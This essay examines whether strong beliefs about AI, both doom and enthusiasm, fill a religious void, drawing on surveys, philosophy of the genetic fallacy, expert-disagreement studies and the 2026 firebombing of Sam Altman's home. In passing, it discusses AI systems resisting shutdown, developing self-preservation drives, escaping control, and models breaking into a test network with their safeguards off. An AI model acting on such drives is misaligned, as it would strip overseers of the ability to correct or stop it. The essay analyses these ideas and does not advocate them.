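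The findings conflict less with Krier's claim about enthusiasts. If religious people are more negative about AI, less religious people are more positive, and some of them could be filling a religious void. But they may just lack religious objections to AI. The American survey included only religious people, so it provides no evidence about people with no religious affiliation. In both countries the researchers studied ordinary samples, which presumably included few people preoccupied with AI.

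The link between religion and views on AI also varies with the group surveyed and the question asked. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares the views of AI researchers and the public on AI that could have experiences of its own. More religious members of the public were more in favor of regulating or banning such systems, while more religious AI researchers were more likely to say that governments should encourage their development. If strong views on AI simply filled a religious void, we would expect the least religious researchers to be the keenest to create these systems.

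Religious people may even be more willing than others to turn to AI for moral guidance, which religion also provides. For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues asked 695 Americans in 2025 how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot, from "never" to "once a day or more". People who prayed and attended services more often, or called themselves more religious, did so more often. This seems to be mainly because they consulted a range of nonreligious sources more often, and to a lesser extent because they saw chatbots as having more moral authority.

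If chatbots were replacing priests, people without a priest should have been their main users. In this study, AI seems to add to religion instead. But asking a chatbot whether to forgive a brother is very different from believing that AI will save or destroy the world. The study is therefore evidence against chatbots replacing priests, but not against strong views on AI replacing religion.

### The communities most worried about AI

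General surveys contain few people with consuming views about AI. Effective altruists are a more promising group to study because many of them work on the risks of AI, although others work on poverty or animal welfare. In the *EA Survey 2022*, 79.81% of the 3,567 respondents were atheist, agnostic or nonreligious, a similar share to 2019. These figures appear to be the newest, since the 2024 survey didn't ask about religion.

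Readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, overlap with the rationalists and are another possible source of evidence. *ACX Survey Results 2025* drew 5,975 responses. Alexander's summary doesn't give a religious breakdown, but he released the answers of about 5,500 people, so anyone could check for a link between religion and views on AI if the questionnaire covered both.

The effective altruism movement is about 80% nonreligious, but this is weaker evidence for Krier than it first appears, because much of the difference from the general population could have other causes, starting with age. The average respondent to the EA survey was 29. According to Catholic News Agency (2025), 46% of Generation Z Americans and 42% of millennials had no religion in 2024, compared with 19% of those born between 1928 and 1945. The movement's 80% should therefore be compared with about 44%, a figure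 that is itself rough because many effective altruists aren't American.

Education and politics probably explain part of the remaining gap. In the EA survey, 38% of respondents had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and about 77% leaned left while 2.9% leaned right. In the United States, people on the left are less religious than people on the right. A chess club of young, left-leaning graduates of famous universities would also contain few churchgoers, but that would not be evidence that its members play chess as a replacement for religion.

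Differences in occupation can similarly make religion appear to affect how much people worry about AI. Suppose a town has 1,000 programmers, of whom 70% are nonreligious, and 1,000 other workers, of whom 30% are. Suppose also that 10% of programmers and 1% of the others worry a great deal about AI, regardless of religion. The town has 100 worried programmers, 70 of them nonreligious, and 10 other worried workers, 3 of them nonreligious. Overall, 7.3% of nonreligious workers worry, compared with 3.7% of religious workers. The nonreligious are about twice as likely to worry, although religion makes no difference within either group.

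The work itself may also make people less religious, if Jackson and colleagues are right that exposure to automation contributes to religious decline. Their study, *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, also notes that the share of Americans without a religion doubled between 2005 and 2020. The rationalists and effective altruists built their communities during those years, when any movement that recruited students would have drawn many with no religion.

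A mostly secular community tends to stay that way. A commenter on the EA survey points out that people like groups where a decent share of the members resemble them, so a group can remain lopsided after the original cause has gone. A devout Baptist who worries about AI may visit one meeting, feel out of place and not return. He would then be missing from the survey even though he still worries about AI.

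Researchers could avoid many of these problems by comparing effective altruists who work on AI with those who work on malaria, since the two groups are likely to be fairly similar in age, education and politics. If the AI group were more likely to have lost a religion, or to have felt aimless before joining, that would be much stronger evidence for Krier's claim than the 80% figure. The published survey results don't include this comparison or show how many nonreligious members were once religious.

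### The evidence on enthusiasts

There is less research on people who love AI. Nobody seems to have reversed Oldemburgo de Mello's question and asked accelerationists whether they would still want AI built as fast as possible if it cured no diseases and made nobody richer. Some might say yes, because they see the growth of intelligence as good in itself. Without such a study, the argument that enthusiasm for AI fills a void comes mostly from commentators who dislike that enthusiasm.

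The essayist Freddie deBoer gives one of the more developed versions of this claim in *The Rage of the AI Guy*. He argues that people are excited about AI because they are dissatisfied with modern life and no longer believe that it can gradually improve. He also thinks people naturally assume that they live in the most important time in history because they are alive in it. He places AI enthusiasts in a long line of people who expected a great break in history, including the Jacobins and the Xhosa who slaughtered their cattle because a girl had prophesied a rebirth.

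The first cause resembles Krier's gap in purpose. deBoer says that societies have failed to offer visions of lives that are "ordinary but noble and valuable", and someone who can't find such a life may well prefer to wait for a new world. deBoer thinks the second cause affects everyone, himself included, so it can't explain why one person becomes an enthusiast and a neighbor doesn't.

Krier's main evidence is the anger of people with strong views on AI. He describes the political scientist Yascha Mounk as furious with the writer Jia Tolentino just because she doesn't like or use chatbots, and he sees the same resentment among AI fans on Reddit. He argues that people who are confident about the future have no reason to be upset when others doubt it. That is a fair observation, but people also get angry when they think others are ignoring something important. Doctors lose their temper with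 patients who refuse vaccines, and we don't usually infer that those doctors are filling a religious void.

deBoer's essay also contains a good example of how guesses about motives go wrong. He suspected that Mounk was defensive because he had AI do most of his writing. Mounk denied it and called the sentence libelous, and deBoer added a note accepting the denial. If an attentive reader can be that wrong about one writer's habits, he can also be wrong about what thousands of strangers need.

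deBoer's argument also depends on how likely great change is. He says the best bet anyone can make is that tomorrow will be more or less like today. On that assumption, belief in a coming transformation looks strange enough to need a psychological explanation. Someone who thinks the transformation is already under way will conclude that most believers are responding to what is happening, and will wonder instead about the psychology of those who deny it.

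The evidence for Krier's claim therefore differs between opponents and enthusiasts of AI. Researchers have studied opponents more carefully, but they measured anxiety, threat and moral conviction, not purpose. The evidence on enthusiasts is mostly commentary, and the little survey evidence suggests that people with good social lives are more positive about AI, which does not point to a void. However, the clearest personal accounts of filling a void come from people who filled it with a hopeful story about technology.

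### Three life stories

Émile Torres, the critic of TESCREAL, is the best single example in support of Krier's claim. Torres grew up evangelical, left the faith and embraced transhumanism, which they have said filled "a religion-shaped hole". Religion News Service reports that in the early 2010s they were writing about AI and the future of civilization alongside some of the movement's best-known members. They now call themself an "ardent apostate" from the movement.

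This fits the order that substitution requires, since Torres lost their religion first and the new belief then served some of the same purposes. But it is a memory, and Torres, who has since developed a theory that such movements are secular religions, has a reason to remember their own past that way. Torres now argues that trying to build the utopia would end in human extinction, and has spent years opposing the people who want it. Someone who accepts Krier's claim may suspect that this opposition fills the same religious void, but it is just as possible that Torres studied the movement closely, concluded that it was dangerous and said so.

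Andrew Curran, who comments on AI online, has described regaining hope in 2022. If AI restored that hope, this is another case of a hopeful view of AI giving someone something they had been missing. It fits Krier's claim less well than Torres's story does, because hope is different from purpose. A patient who learns of a promising new drug can regain hope without gaining a purpose. Curran's remark also doesn't show that religion was what had been missing, since many people lose hope over politics, illness or money.

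The third case is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has devoted himself to AI for a quarter of a century but reversed his view of what people should do about it. In 2000, according to Religion News Service, he welcomed the singularity and wanted people to help bring it about. He now wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

This could support Krier, since a person who needs AI to matter can meet that need by being for it or against it. It also resembles the pattern Hoffer described. But an honest change of mind would look the same from outside. Yudkowsky came to think that developers could not control what they would build. Anyone who agreed, and who expected superintelligence to be enormously powerful, would have good reason to switch from promoting it to opposing it. His hopes also changed less than his advice. Ozy Brennan describes him as one of the most "anti-death people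 I have ever met", which fits both his early desire for the singularity and his present fear of it.

All three are also unusual in having told their stories in public. Someone who lost a faith and found AI has a more interesting story, and so is more likely to publish it, than someone who read a few papers at work, became worried and changed jobs. Counting published conversions would therefore exaggerate how common such conversions are.

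### Whether anything else would have done

One reply to Krier was that few other subjects could fascinate people as AI does. AI raises old questions about minds, work, death and the future of the species all at once, and people can talk to it. Someone fascinated by AI for these reasons might not have become as absorbed in another subject, such as tax reform. If the reply is right, it undermines Krier's claim that such people would otherwise have fixed on something else.

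The life stories give mixed evidence on this. Torres's supports Krier, since transhumanism replaced Christianity and neither seems to have been irreplaceable. Curran's somewhat supports the reply, because Curran regained hope only in 2022 and had presumably gone without it for a while, with no substitute restoring it. Yudkowsky's also somewhat supports the reply, because he stayed with AI even after he decided that it would probably kill everyone, when a person looking for any great cause could have picked a less frightening one.

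Krier can answer that fascination is different from need. A replacement for AI could be less interesting and still organize a person's life, since people have built their lives around causes that bore almost everyone else. He could add that plenty of people in 1990 had consuming causes and didn't feel the lack of large language models.

That answer fits some people better than others. Someone drawn to AI mainly by the intellectual puzzle might otherwise have become a mathematician, and mathematics is an absorbing subject but doesn't offer a story that explains everything else. A person who was drawn by the thought of saving humanity might have joined the campaign against nuclear weapons, which would be much closer to what Krier had in mind. Asking people what first attracted them to AI, before asking what they now think of it, would be a simple way to start telling these two groups apart.

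## What a psychological explanation says about whether a belief is true

Krier set aside whether beliefs about AI are accurate, but many people who make similar remarks doubt a belief because it thrills or comforts those who hold it. Lindsay, in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, writes that excitement about AGI is "white hot, and that makes me suspicious". Suspicion is a good reason to look more closely. But people were also excited about powered flight, which proved possible, so excitement doesn't settle whether a belief is true.

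### Causes and reasons

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief false merely because of how someone came to hold it. Suppose a man is late for his flight and decides it must be delayed, because he can't bear to miss it. His belief comes from a wish, but the flight may still be delayed, and he has to check the departures board to find out.

The writer C. S. Lewis named a common form of this mistake "Bulverism" in 1941. He invented a boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who heard his mother dismiss his father's claim about triangles by saying he only made it because he was a man. Bulver realized that he would never have to refute anybody, because he could assume that his opponents were wrong and explain how they came to be so silly. A reader of *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (A Pilgrim in Narnia, 2017) quotes Lewis's summary, that Bulverism "tries to show that the other man has causes and not reasons", while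 the Bulverist credits himself with reasons. Someone who calls doomers depressed or accelerationists greedy without addressing their arguments is making the same mistake.

Lewis compared such disputes to one about whether a man has as much money in the bank as he thinks. To settle it, people have to check his arithmetic rather than study his wishes. His wishes become relevant only if the arithmetic is wrong, as an explanation of the error.

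This is good advice for anyone who can check the arithmetic, but most people can't check forecasts about AI. They rely on people who have studied the subject, so it matters how those people reached their view. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. We can't search through all possible games ourselves, so we trust its moves because we know how the program chooses them. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, makes a similar point about people. If someone's belief came from a reliable process, such as looking at a cat from a few feet away in daylight, that is a good reason to think the belief is true.

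### The debunking argument

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because what caused it does not track the truth. Applied to a person whose need for purpose led them to a forecast about AI, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A need caused the belief.
2. The need would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. The person has no independent evidence for the belief.
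4. Therefore the person's belief is unjustified.

The conclusion is about the believer, not AI. The man at the airport, for example, had no good reason to think his flight was delayed, even if it was.

The argument depends heavily on the third premise. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) discusses the theory that people believe in God because human minds are too quick to detect invisible agents. It grants that this origin would be irrelevant if there were incontrovertible direct evidence for God, but holds that there is none. If there is none, the theory removes one of the few remaining reasons for belief.

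For AI, the first premise is true of some people at most. The second is doubtful even for them, and Krier's own claim that they would otherwise fix on something else makes it more doubtful. If any grand cause would satisfy a person's need, the need can't explain why she chose AI over climate change or animal rights. She may have been influenced by her friends, but she may also have been persuaded by the evidence.

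Whether the third premise holds depends on the forecast. The belief that AI is a very big deal now has plenty of independent support. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic benefits from this result, but others have checked it, which closely follows Lewis's advice to check the sum. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, also confirmed it with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

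In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute also reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since the institute turned the models' safeguards off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result still shows that AI systems can do serious damage if someone directs them to, or if they develop goals that lead them to.

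Neither result shows that superintelligence will kill everyone, or that it will end disease. The evidence for those forecasts is indirect, and people have to judge how far to trust a long argument about systems that don't exist yet. The third premise fails for someone who has carefully weighed that evidence. It may well hold for someone who heard the forecast from friends, liked how it felt and never looked further. Two people can therefore hold the same belief about extinction when only one of them is justified.

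A need can also distort how a person weighs evidence, so someone who has read the research may still misjudge it. A better check is whether people without that need find the same evidence convincing.

### What one believer's word is worth

An example with invented numbers can show how much a person's appetite for grand stories should affect the weight others give to her beliefs. Suppose a listener thinks a forecast about AI has a 20% chance of being true, then learns that Anna, who has studied the subject, believes it. If Anna lacks the appetite, there is a 60% chance she would believe the forecast if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If she has the appetite, there is a 90% chance she would believe it either way.

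In 100 such cases, the forecast is true in 20 and false in 80. Without the appetite, Anna believes 12 of the true forecasts and 8 of the false ones, so 60% of the forecasts she believes are true. With the appetite, she believes 18 of the true forecasts and 72 of the false ones, so 18 of the 90 she believes are true, which is the same 20% the listener started with.

| Anna | Believes if true | Believes if false | Chance it is true if she believes it | Chance it is true if she doesn't |
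|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the appetite | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% | 10% |
| Even chance of either | 0.75 | 0.5 | 27% | 11% |
| Has the appetite | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% | 20% |

The answer for an even chance is 27%, well below 40%, the midpoint between 60% and 20%. This is because people with the appetite believe the forecast much more often, so once the listener learns that Anna believes it, the chance that she has the appetite rises from 50% to 82%.

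However, her belief never lowers the probability below 20%. It would do so only if the appetite made her more likely to believe the forecast when it is false than when it is true. Klement calls such a process "anti-reliable" and says real examples are rare. One is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe. Discovering that someone needs a belief therefore removes a reason to accept it without giving a reason to reject it.

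More believers strengthen the evidence only if they made up their minds separately. Ten people like the Anna in the middle row would raise the probability to about 94% if their judgments were independent. If all ten got the forecast from the same blog, their agreement would be little more evidence than one person's belief.

Anna can also show the listener evidence. If a test result is four times more likely if the forecast is true than if it is false, it should raise the listener's probability from 20% to 50%, whatever psychological need the belief meets for Anna. The listener should only worry that this need made her leave out results that point the other way.

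### "The AI messiah"

Other critics start from the form of the belief instead of the believer's needs. In *The AI messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Briggs (2022) asked readers to imagine a stranger who says that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 100 or 200 years but maybe in 20. The stranger says that people will have heaven on earth if they prepare, and will all die or worse if they don't. Briggs argued that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment, the effort to make AI pursue what people want, have the same form. Because people have made many such claims and all of them have been wrong so far, Briggs gave arguments of this form almost no weight. Briggs also thought that surveys of experts inside the community would not help much, because relying on them would be circular.

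Many of the replies questioned the comparison with failed prophecies. One commenter proposed other comparisons, such as a physicist warning in 1942 that atomic weapons were coming, or an Aztec scout reporting in 1519 that strangers had landed in giant boats. The Aztec priests had a terrible record of prediction, but the Spanish still destroyed the empire. Briggs answered that the relevant comparison was only with claims that a godlike creature is coming and will bring paradise or death.

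Briggs had grouped the claims by their plot, while the commenter grouped them by what happens when a few people or machines gain overwhelming power. It isn't obvious which grouping is right, but the choice matters less than it seems because a record of failure only sets the starting probability. Suppose 98 similar prophecies have all failed. A standard rule of thumb, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives the next prophecy a 1% chance. Evidence 25 times as likely if the prophecy is true as if it is false would raise that to about 20%. So Briggs was right to ask for strong evidence, but people still need to examine the evidence for a new prophecy, even when similar ones have failed.

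Another commenter asked what we should think if the stranger could show that praying to the approaching god worked, that companies had made billions from industrialized prayer, and that the prayers were getting more effective every year. That reply has become stronger since 2022, but it is evidence that something powerful will arrive, and much weaker evidence about whether heaven or death will follow.

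In the clearest reply, a commenter used the example of the weather. If the most optimistic man in the world says that it is a lovely day, his word is very weak evidence, but a person standing next to him can see that the sun is out and would be wrong to doubt it because of who said so. The commenter granted that pointing out people's bad reasons for a belief is a good answer to anyone who argues that it must be true because those people believe it. Another participant said that many effective altruists argue this way, often beginning with the claim that a lot of smart people are worried. Briggs's argument is a fair challenge to them because they are relying on testimony.

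Briggs later separated two ideas that the post had conflated. Briggs still thought messianic claims about AI were very likely to be wrong, but suggested that people from cultures shaped by Christianity or Judaism may simply use messianic language to express their hopes and fears. Briggs added that nobody should become complacent about AI as a result.

### "Religion 2.0"

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made a harsher and funnier case six years before Briggs, in the talk Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). People still read it, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended it three weeks before Krier's post.

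Cegłowski followed the order Lewis recommended, first arguing that the fear of superintelligence is mistaken and then discussing the people who have it. He argued that Stephen Hawking, though brilliant, could not have persuaded a cat to get into a carrier, so great intelligence may not bring power over other minds. Cegłowski's cleverest roommate spent his days playing World of Warcraft, so a clever machine may not try to conquer anything. He also said that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they can hardly expect to give a superintelligence safe values on the first try. Doomers would agree with that last argument, and they consider it a reason not to build a superintelligence.

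He then distinguished two ways of judging a strange claim, using the example of people in robes who come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. On the "inside view", you examine their arguments, and after an hour you may be convinced. On the "outside view", you notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and conclude that they are in a cult. Cegłowski thought AI risk looked bad on the outside view too. He called it "Religion 2.0", a way for atheists to have a God by imagining that they will build one, and said it came with urgency, appeals for money and four routes to immortality.

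He had a personal reason for trusting the outside view. In his twenties, he used to drive home through the forests of Vermont listening to a radio show about conspiracy theories, and he would sometimes pull over, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was very easy to persuade. Someone who would be persuaded of a claim whether or not it was true learns nothing from being persuaded, and so is in the same position as the listener whose friend Anna has the appetite. The outside view is a sensible precaution for someone who can't judge the arguments.

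But Cegłowski began his talk with a case where the kind of people who were worried would have been a poor guide to whether they were right. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists wondered whether the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They were a small group in a remote compound discussing the end of the world, but they settled the matter by calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski anticipated this objection, and said that the physicists understood the laws of nuclear reactions, while nobody has comparable laws for minds. That is a good reason to be less confident about AI in either direction, but not to decide the question by looking at the kind of people who worry about it.

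Later events have also weakened some of his arguments. He said that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment", but the UK government now runs experiments on part of it. He thought that an AI on a server would have to talk people into giving it what it wanted, but the models in the institute's test broke into the network themselves. His argument about motivation has held up better, since those models were doing what the testers had set them to do.

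### Ideas with a religious past

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian Thomas Moynihan finds old Christian arguments on both sides and considers whether an idea's religious origin discredits it.

Krier goes back to a dispute between two German philosophers about the idea of progress. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that progress was only a secular version of the Christian story of the last days, which would make it a borrowed idea that modern people had no right to. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people had come to believe in progress because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive, which let them see history as their own work. Blumenberg thought progress was a reasonable idea, but that people later stretched it too far by expecting it to answer questions Christianity had taught them to ask, such as what history is for.

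Moynihan thinks something similar may be happening with AI. He says ideas such as existential risk are "treacherously well-shaped" to fill the gaps that older religions left when their promises failed. This is close to Krier's remark, except that in Moynihan's account religion itself created the need. If he is right, people from cultures with no tradition of a coming savior or a last judgment should feel less of a gap, which researchers could test.

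He still says that AI systems can present extreme and existential risks, and that the religious echoes are a reason to check for distortions in how people describe them. He expects to find one in the hope that a well-aligned AGI will give humanity a final, perfect answer and end history. He also suspects that he made a similar mistake at the end of his 2020 book on the idea of human extinction.

A belief's history is more useful for deciding where to look for errors than for debunking the belief. The argument that a capable system would resist being switched off has no obvious roots in Christianity, and people can test it on real systems. The assumption that the future must be either paradise or extinction could still be true, but it deserves more suspicion because someone raised on stories of heaven and hell may find it natural without having a reason to believe it.

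### Motives for calm

People who expect nothing dramatic from AI also have needs that their belief could meet. A couple with a mortgage and two small children would like the next twenty years to resemble the last twenty. A translator near the end of her career may not want to believe that a machine will soon do her job, and a columnist may enjoy feeling more sensible than everyone else. Suppose such a person would reject a forecast of upheaval with probability 0.9 whether it is true or false. Their rejection leaves the listener's probability that the forecast is true at 20%. If Anna lacked the appetite, her rejection would lower it to 10%.

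Company staff are a more complicated case, because their employer's interests could explain both soothing and exciting statements about AI, and so don't explain much about either. Krier's employer would probably face less regulation if people thought that fear of AI mostly reflected the psychology of the people who felt it, but it can also gain from excitement, which attracts investors and engineers. A month before Krier's post, his chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity" and that AGI could arrive in four years or even sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

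Statements are more informative when the speaker gives something up to make them. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned about extinction, he gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the field. A person with a financial motive would have stayed and kept quiet. Coxon could still have had the motive Krier described, since leaving a job to warn the world might give someone a strong sense of purpose.

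Krier's picture of AGI as many models with different purposes is convenient for a company that sells such models. It may still be correct, and we can find out by watching what companies build and how it behaves. His claim about purpose likewise depends on evidence about people's lives. Rejecting it because Google pays him would be Bulverism.

### What divides informed people

A few people's needs are probably not the main source of disagreement about AI, because experts without those needs disagree too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in the field. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can control, and tended to think that the risks are overstated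 and that we can always turn off a system that behaves badly. The other group saw future AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation.

The table gives the average agreement with three statements, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
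| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The industry figures are hard to explain by self-interest alone. People in industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated, as you would expect given their interests, but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. There were only about 18 of them, so neither difference from the academics is strong evidence.

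Knowledge of the safety literature also varied. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, although it names the step in the doomers' argument that an AI with almost any goal would resist being shut down. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. But people who are already worried may also be the ones who read about them, and the links were fairly weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23.

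About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program. Still, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Worry about AI evidently extends beyond people who treat it as a cause. Field also had participants read a short text, usually a warning about technology, and found no clear change in their views afterwards.

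A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether argument can bring people together. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much stronger one in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), an adversarial collaboration in which 22 people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mainly forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much toward the other's view.

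The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The researchers expected one of the best candidates to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty. But the two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe effects within a thousand years, such as a collapse in population or very low well-being. The concerned group put the probability at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%.

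These skeptics therefore thought AI was important, and the concerned group knew of the objections. They differed largely in how they expected the later decades of this century to go. There is little direct evidence about those decades, so people must decide whether to put more trust in an argument or in the record of the past. Briggs and the commenters disagreed about the same thing. A need for purpose or for calm could influence that decision, but neither study measured these needs.

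## When a cause that gives purpose helps and when it harms

Krier added that filling a gap in purpose this way is not always bad. It can help or harm the person, the cause and public debate, and it may help one while harming another. A man who spends every evening campaigning for AI regulation may help pass a law but lose his marriage. A woman who makes her closest friends in an accelerationist group chat may be happier than she has been in years, while her insults make public debate worse.

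### What people get from a cause

Some rationalists have tried to meet religious needs without religious belief. In 2011 Raymond Arnold organized a winter gathering for rationalists in New York that grew into the Secular Solstice, which several other cities now hold. People sing and listen to speeches while the lights gradually go out. After a period of darkness the lights return, and the songs turn to what humanity might achieve. Arnold wrote about the dangers of ritual as well as its value, and the worry is reasonable, because singing about an idea with many friends can make it feel true.

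Nonreligious gatherings seem to bring people together much as religious services do. In 2021 Sarah Charles and colleagues compared Christian services with those of Sunday Assembly, a network of congregations for nonreligious people, and found that both made people feel closer to one another by similar amounts. The participants had chosen to attend, so others might benefit less. In 2010 the sociologists Chaeyoon Lim and Robert Putnam found that American churchgoers were more satisfied with their lives largely because of their friends in the congregation. These friendships mattered most to people who considered religion important to their identity. A community built around AI could presumably offer both friends and a shared identity, whether or not its forecasts were right.

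Working for a cause may also be good for people. Malte Klar and Tim Kasser reported in 2009 that more politically active people tended to have higher well-being. In an experiment they ran, students who wrote to the head of their cafeteria about ethical matters felt more energetic afterwards than those who wrote about things like the taste of the food. But how students felt after writing one letter is weak evidence of how twenty years of campaigning affects someone, especially for a cause as frightening as preventing human extinction.

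The cause can benefit too. Preventing a catastrophe helps everyone, including those who did nothing, so each person has little selfish reason to contribute. People who find the work meaningful will do it anyway, even when it is dull and badly paid. But they may also find it hard to accept good news. A doomer whose job, friends and sense of purpose all depend on AI being dangerous would lose a great deal if someone showed that it was safe. An accelerationist would have the same trouble accepting that AI would be only a modest success.

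### Harmonious and obsessive passion

In 2003 the psychologist Robert Vallerand and colleagues distinguished two kinds of passion for an activity. A person with a harmonious passion has taken up the activity freely and can put it down when something else matters more. A person with an obsessive passion feels she must do it, often because her self-esteem or other people's acceptance depends on it, and it crowds out the rest of her life. In one study, they surveyed cyclists in Quebec and contacted them again in winter. Those who were still riding had scored higher on obsessive passion than those who had stopped, but not on harmonious passion.

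The hours someone spends on AI therefore don't show which kind of passion she has. Two safety researchers might both work sixty hours a week. One enjoys her sister's wedding, while the other checks her phone throughout the ceremony and resents the guests for not talking about extinction.

Blanka Rip, Vallerand and a colleague applied the distinction between harmonious and obsessive passion to political and religious causes in 2012. Among supporters of independence for Quebec, harmonious passion was associated with peaceful activism and obsessive passion with more aggressive tactics. Among practicing Muslims, those with an obsessive passion were more likely to respond to a threat to their identity with hatred. That hatred was associated with support for extremism. Both studies were small and relied on what people said about themselves.

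The psychologist Arie Kruglanski's theory of extremism starts from a need close to the gap in purpose that Krier describes. Kruglanski and his colleagues argue that people want to matter, especially after a humiliation or when they see a chance to be a hero. How they act on that wish depends on what they believe makes a person matter and on what the people around them admire. The same wish could lead one man to join a violent militia and another to train as a paramedic.

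In 2017 Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Kruglanski tested the theory on nearly 1,500 people who had become extremists in the United States. Those who had suffered setbacks at work or in their relationships were more likely to have used violence, and so were those with extremist friends or relatives. But everyone in the data was an extremist, so the study can't show what share of people who suffer such setbacks never hurt anyone, though it is presumably nearly all of them.

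### When people give up

A bleak view of the future can also lead people to do less. Avery Goods, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, surveyed 2,053 Americans in April 2024 and described the results for the university's Center for Political Studies. She asked five questions to measure what she calls an apocalyptic mindset, including how dark America's future looks and whether the country can overcome its problems. People who scored higher were less involved in rallies, donations, campaign work and other political activities apart from voting. The most pessimistic third were also up to 10% less motivated to vote in that year's presidential election, though Goods doesn't know how many of them voted.

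In the survey of beliefs about the end of the world, by contrast, people who thought the end was near were more willing to support extreme action. The two results are compatible, because Goods's scale partly measures whether people think problems can be solved, and someone who thinks they can't has little reason to volunteer. A doomer who believes that a treaty could still save everyone has more reason to act than one who has given up.

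Goods also found that nonreligious people tended to score higher than Christians. This is at best weak support for Krier's claim. Nonreligious people may feel bleaker because they lack something religion provides, but people who think nothing can be done have not found a purpose in the disaster they expect.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The worst fear about a cause like this is that someone will kill for it. At about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate but injured nobody. Authorities say that less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down.

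According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), police found kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning" on the man charged in connection with the attack. The document argued against AI, called for the killing of AI executives and their investors, and listed names and addresses. It ended with a letter to Altman saying that if Altman lived, it would be "a sign from the divine" to redeem himself. The phrase is religious, but it is far too little to establish that AI had filled a religious void for its writer.

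He had written about AI under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and had said it was "time to actually act", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*. Some of his messages were on a public server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. The group condemned the attack and said he had posted 34 messages there over about two years and had no other involvement, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). In a podcast interview that January, he had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence.

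According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026), the state charges include two counts of attempted murder and several counts involving arson and incendiary devices. They carry 19 years to life in prison. He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. Newsday (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson on 5 May.

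His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis and said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), she called the case "a property crime at best".

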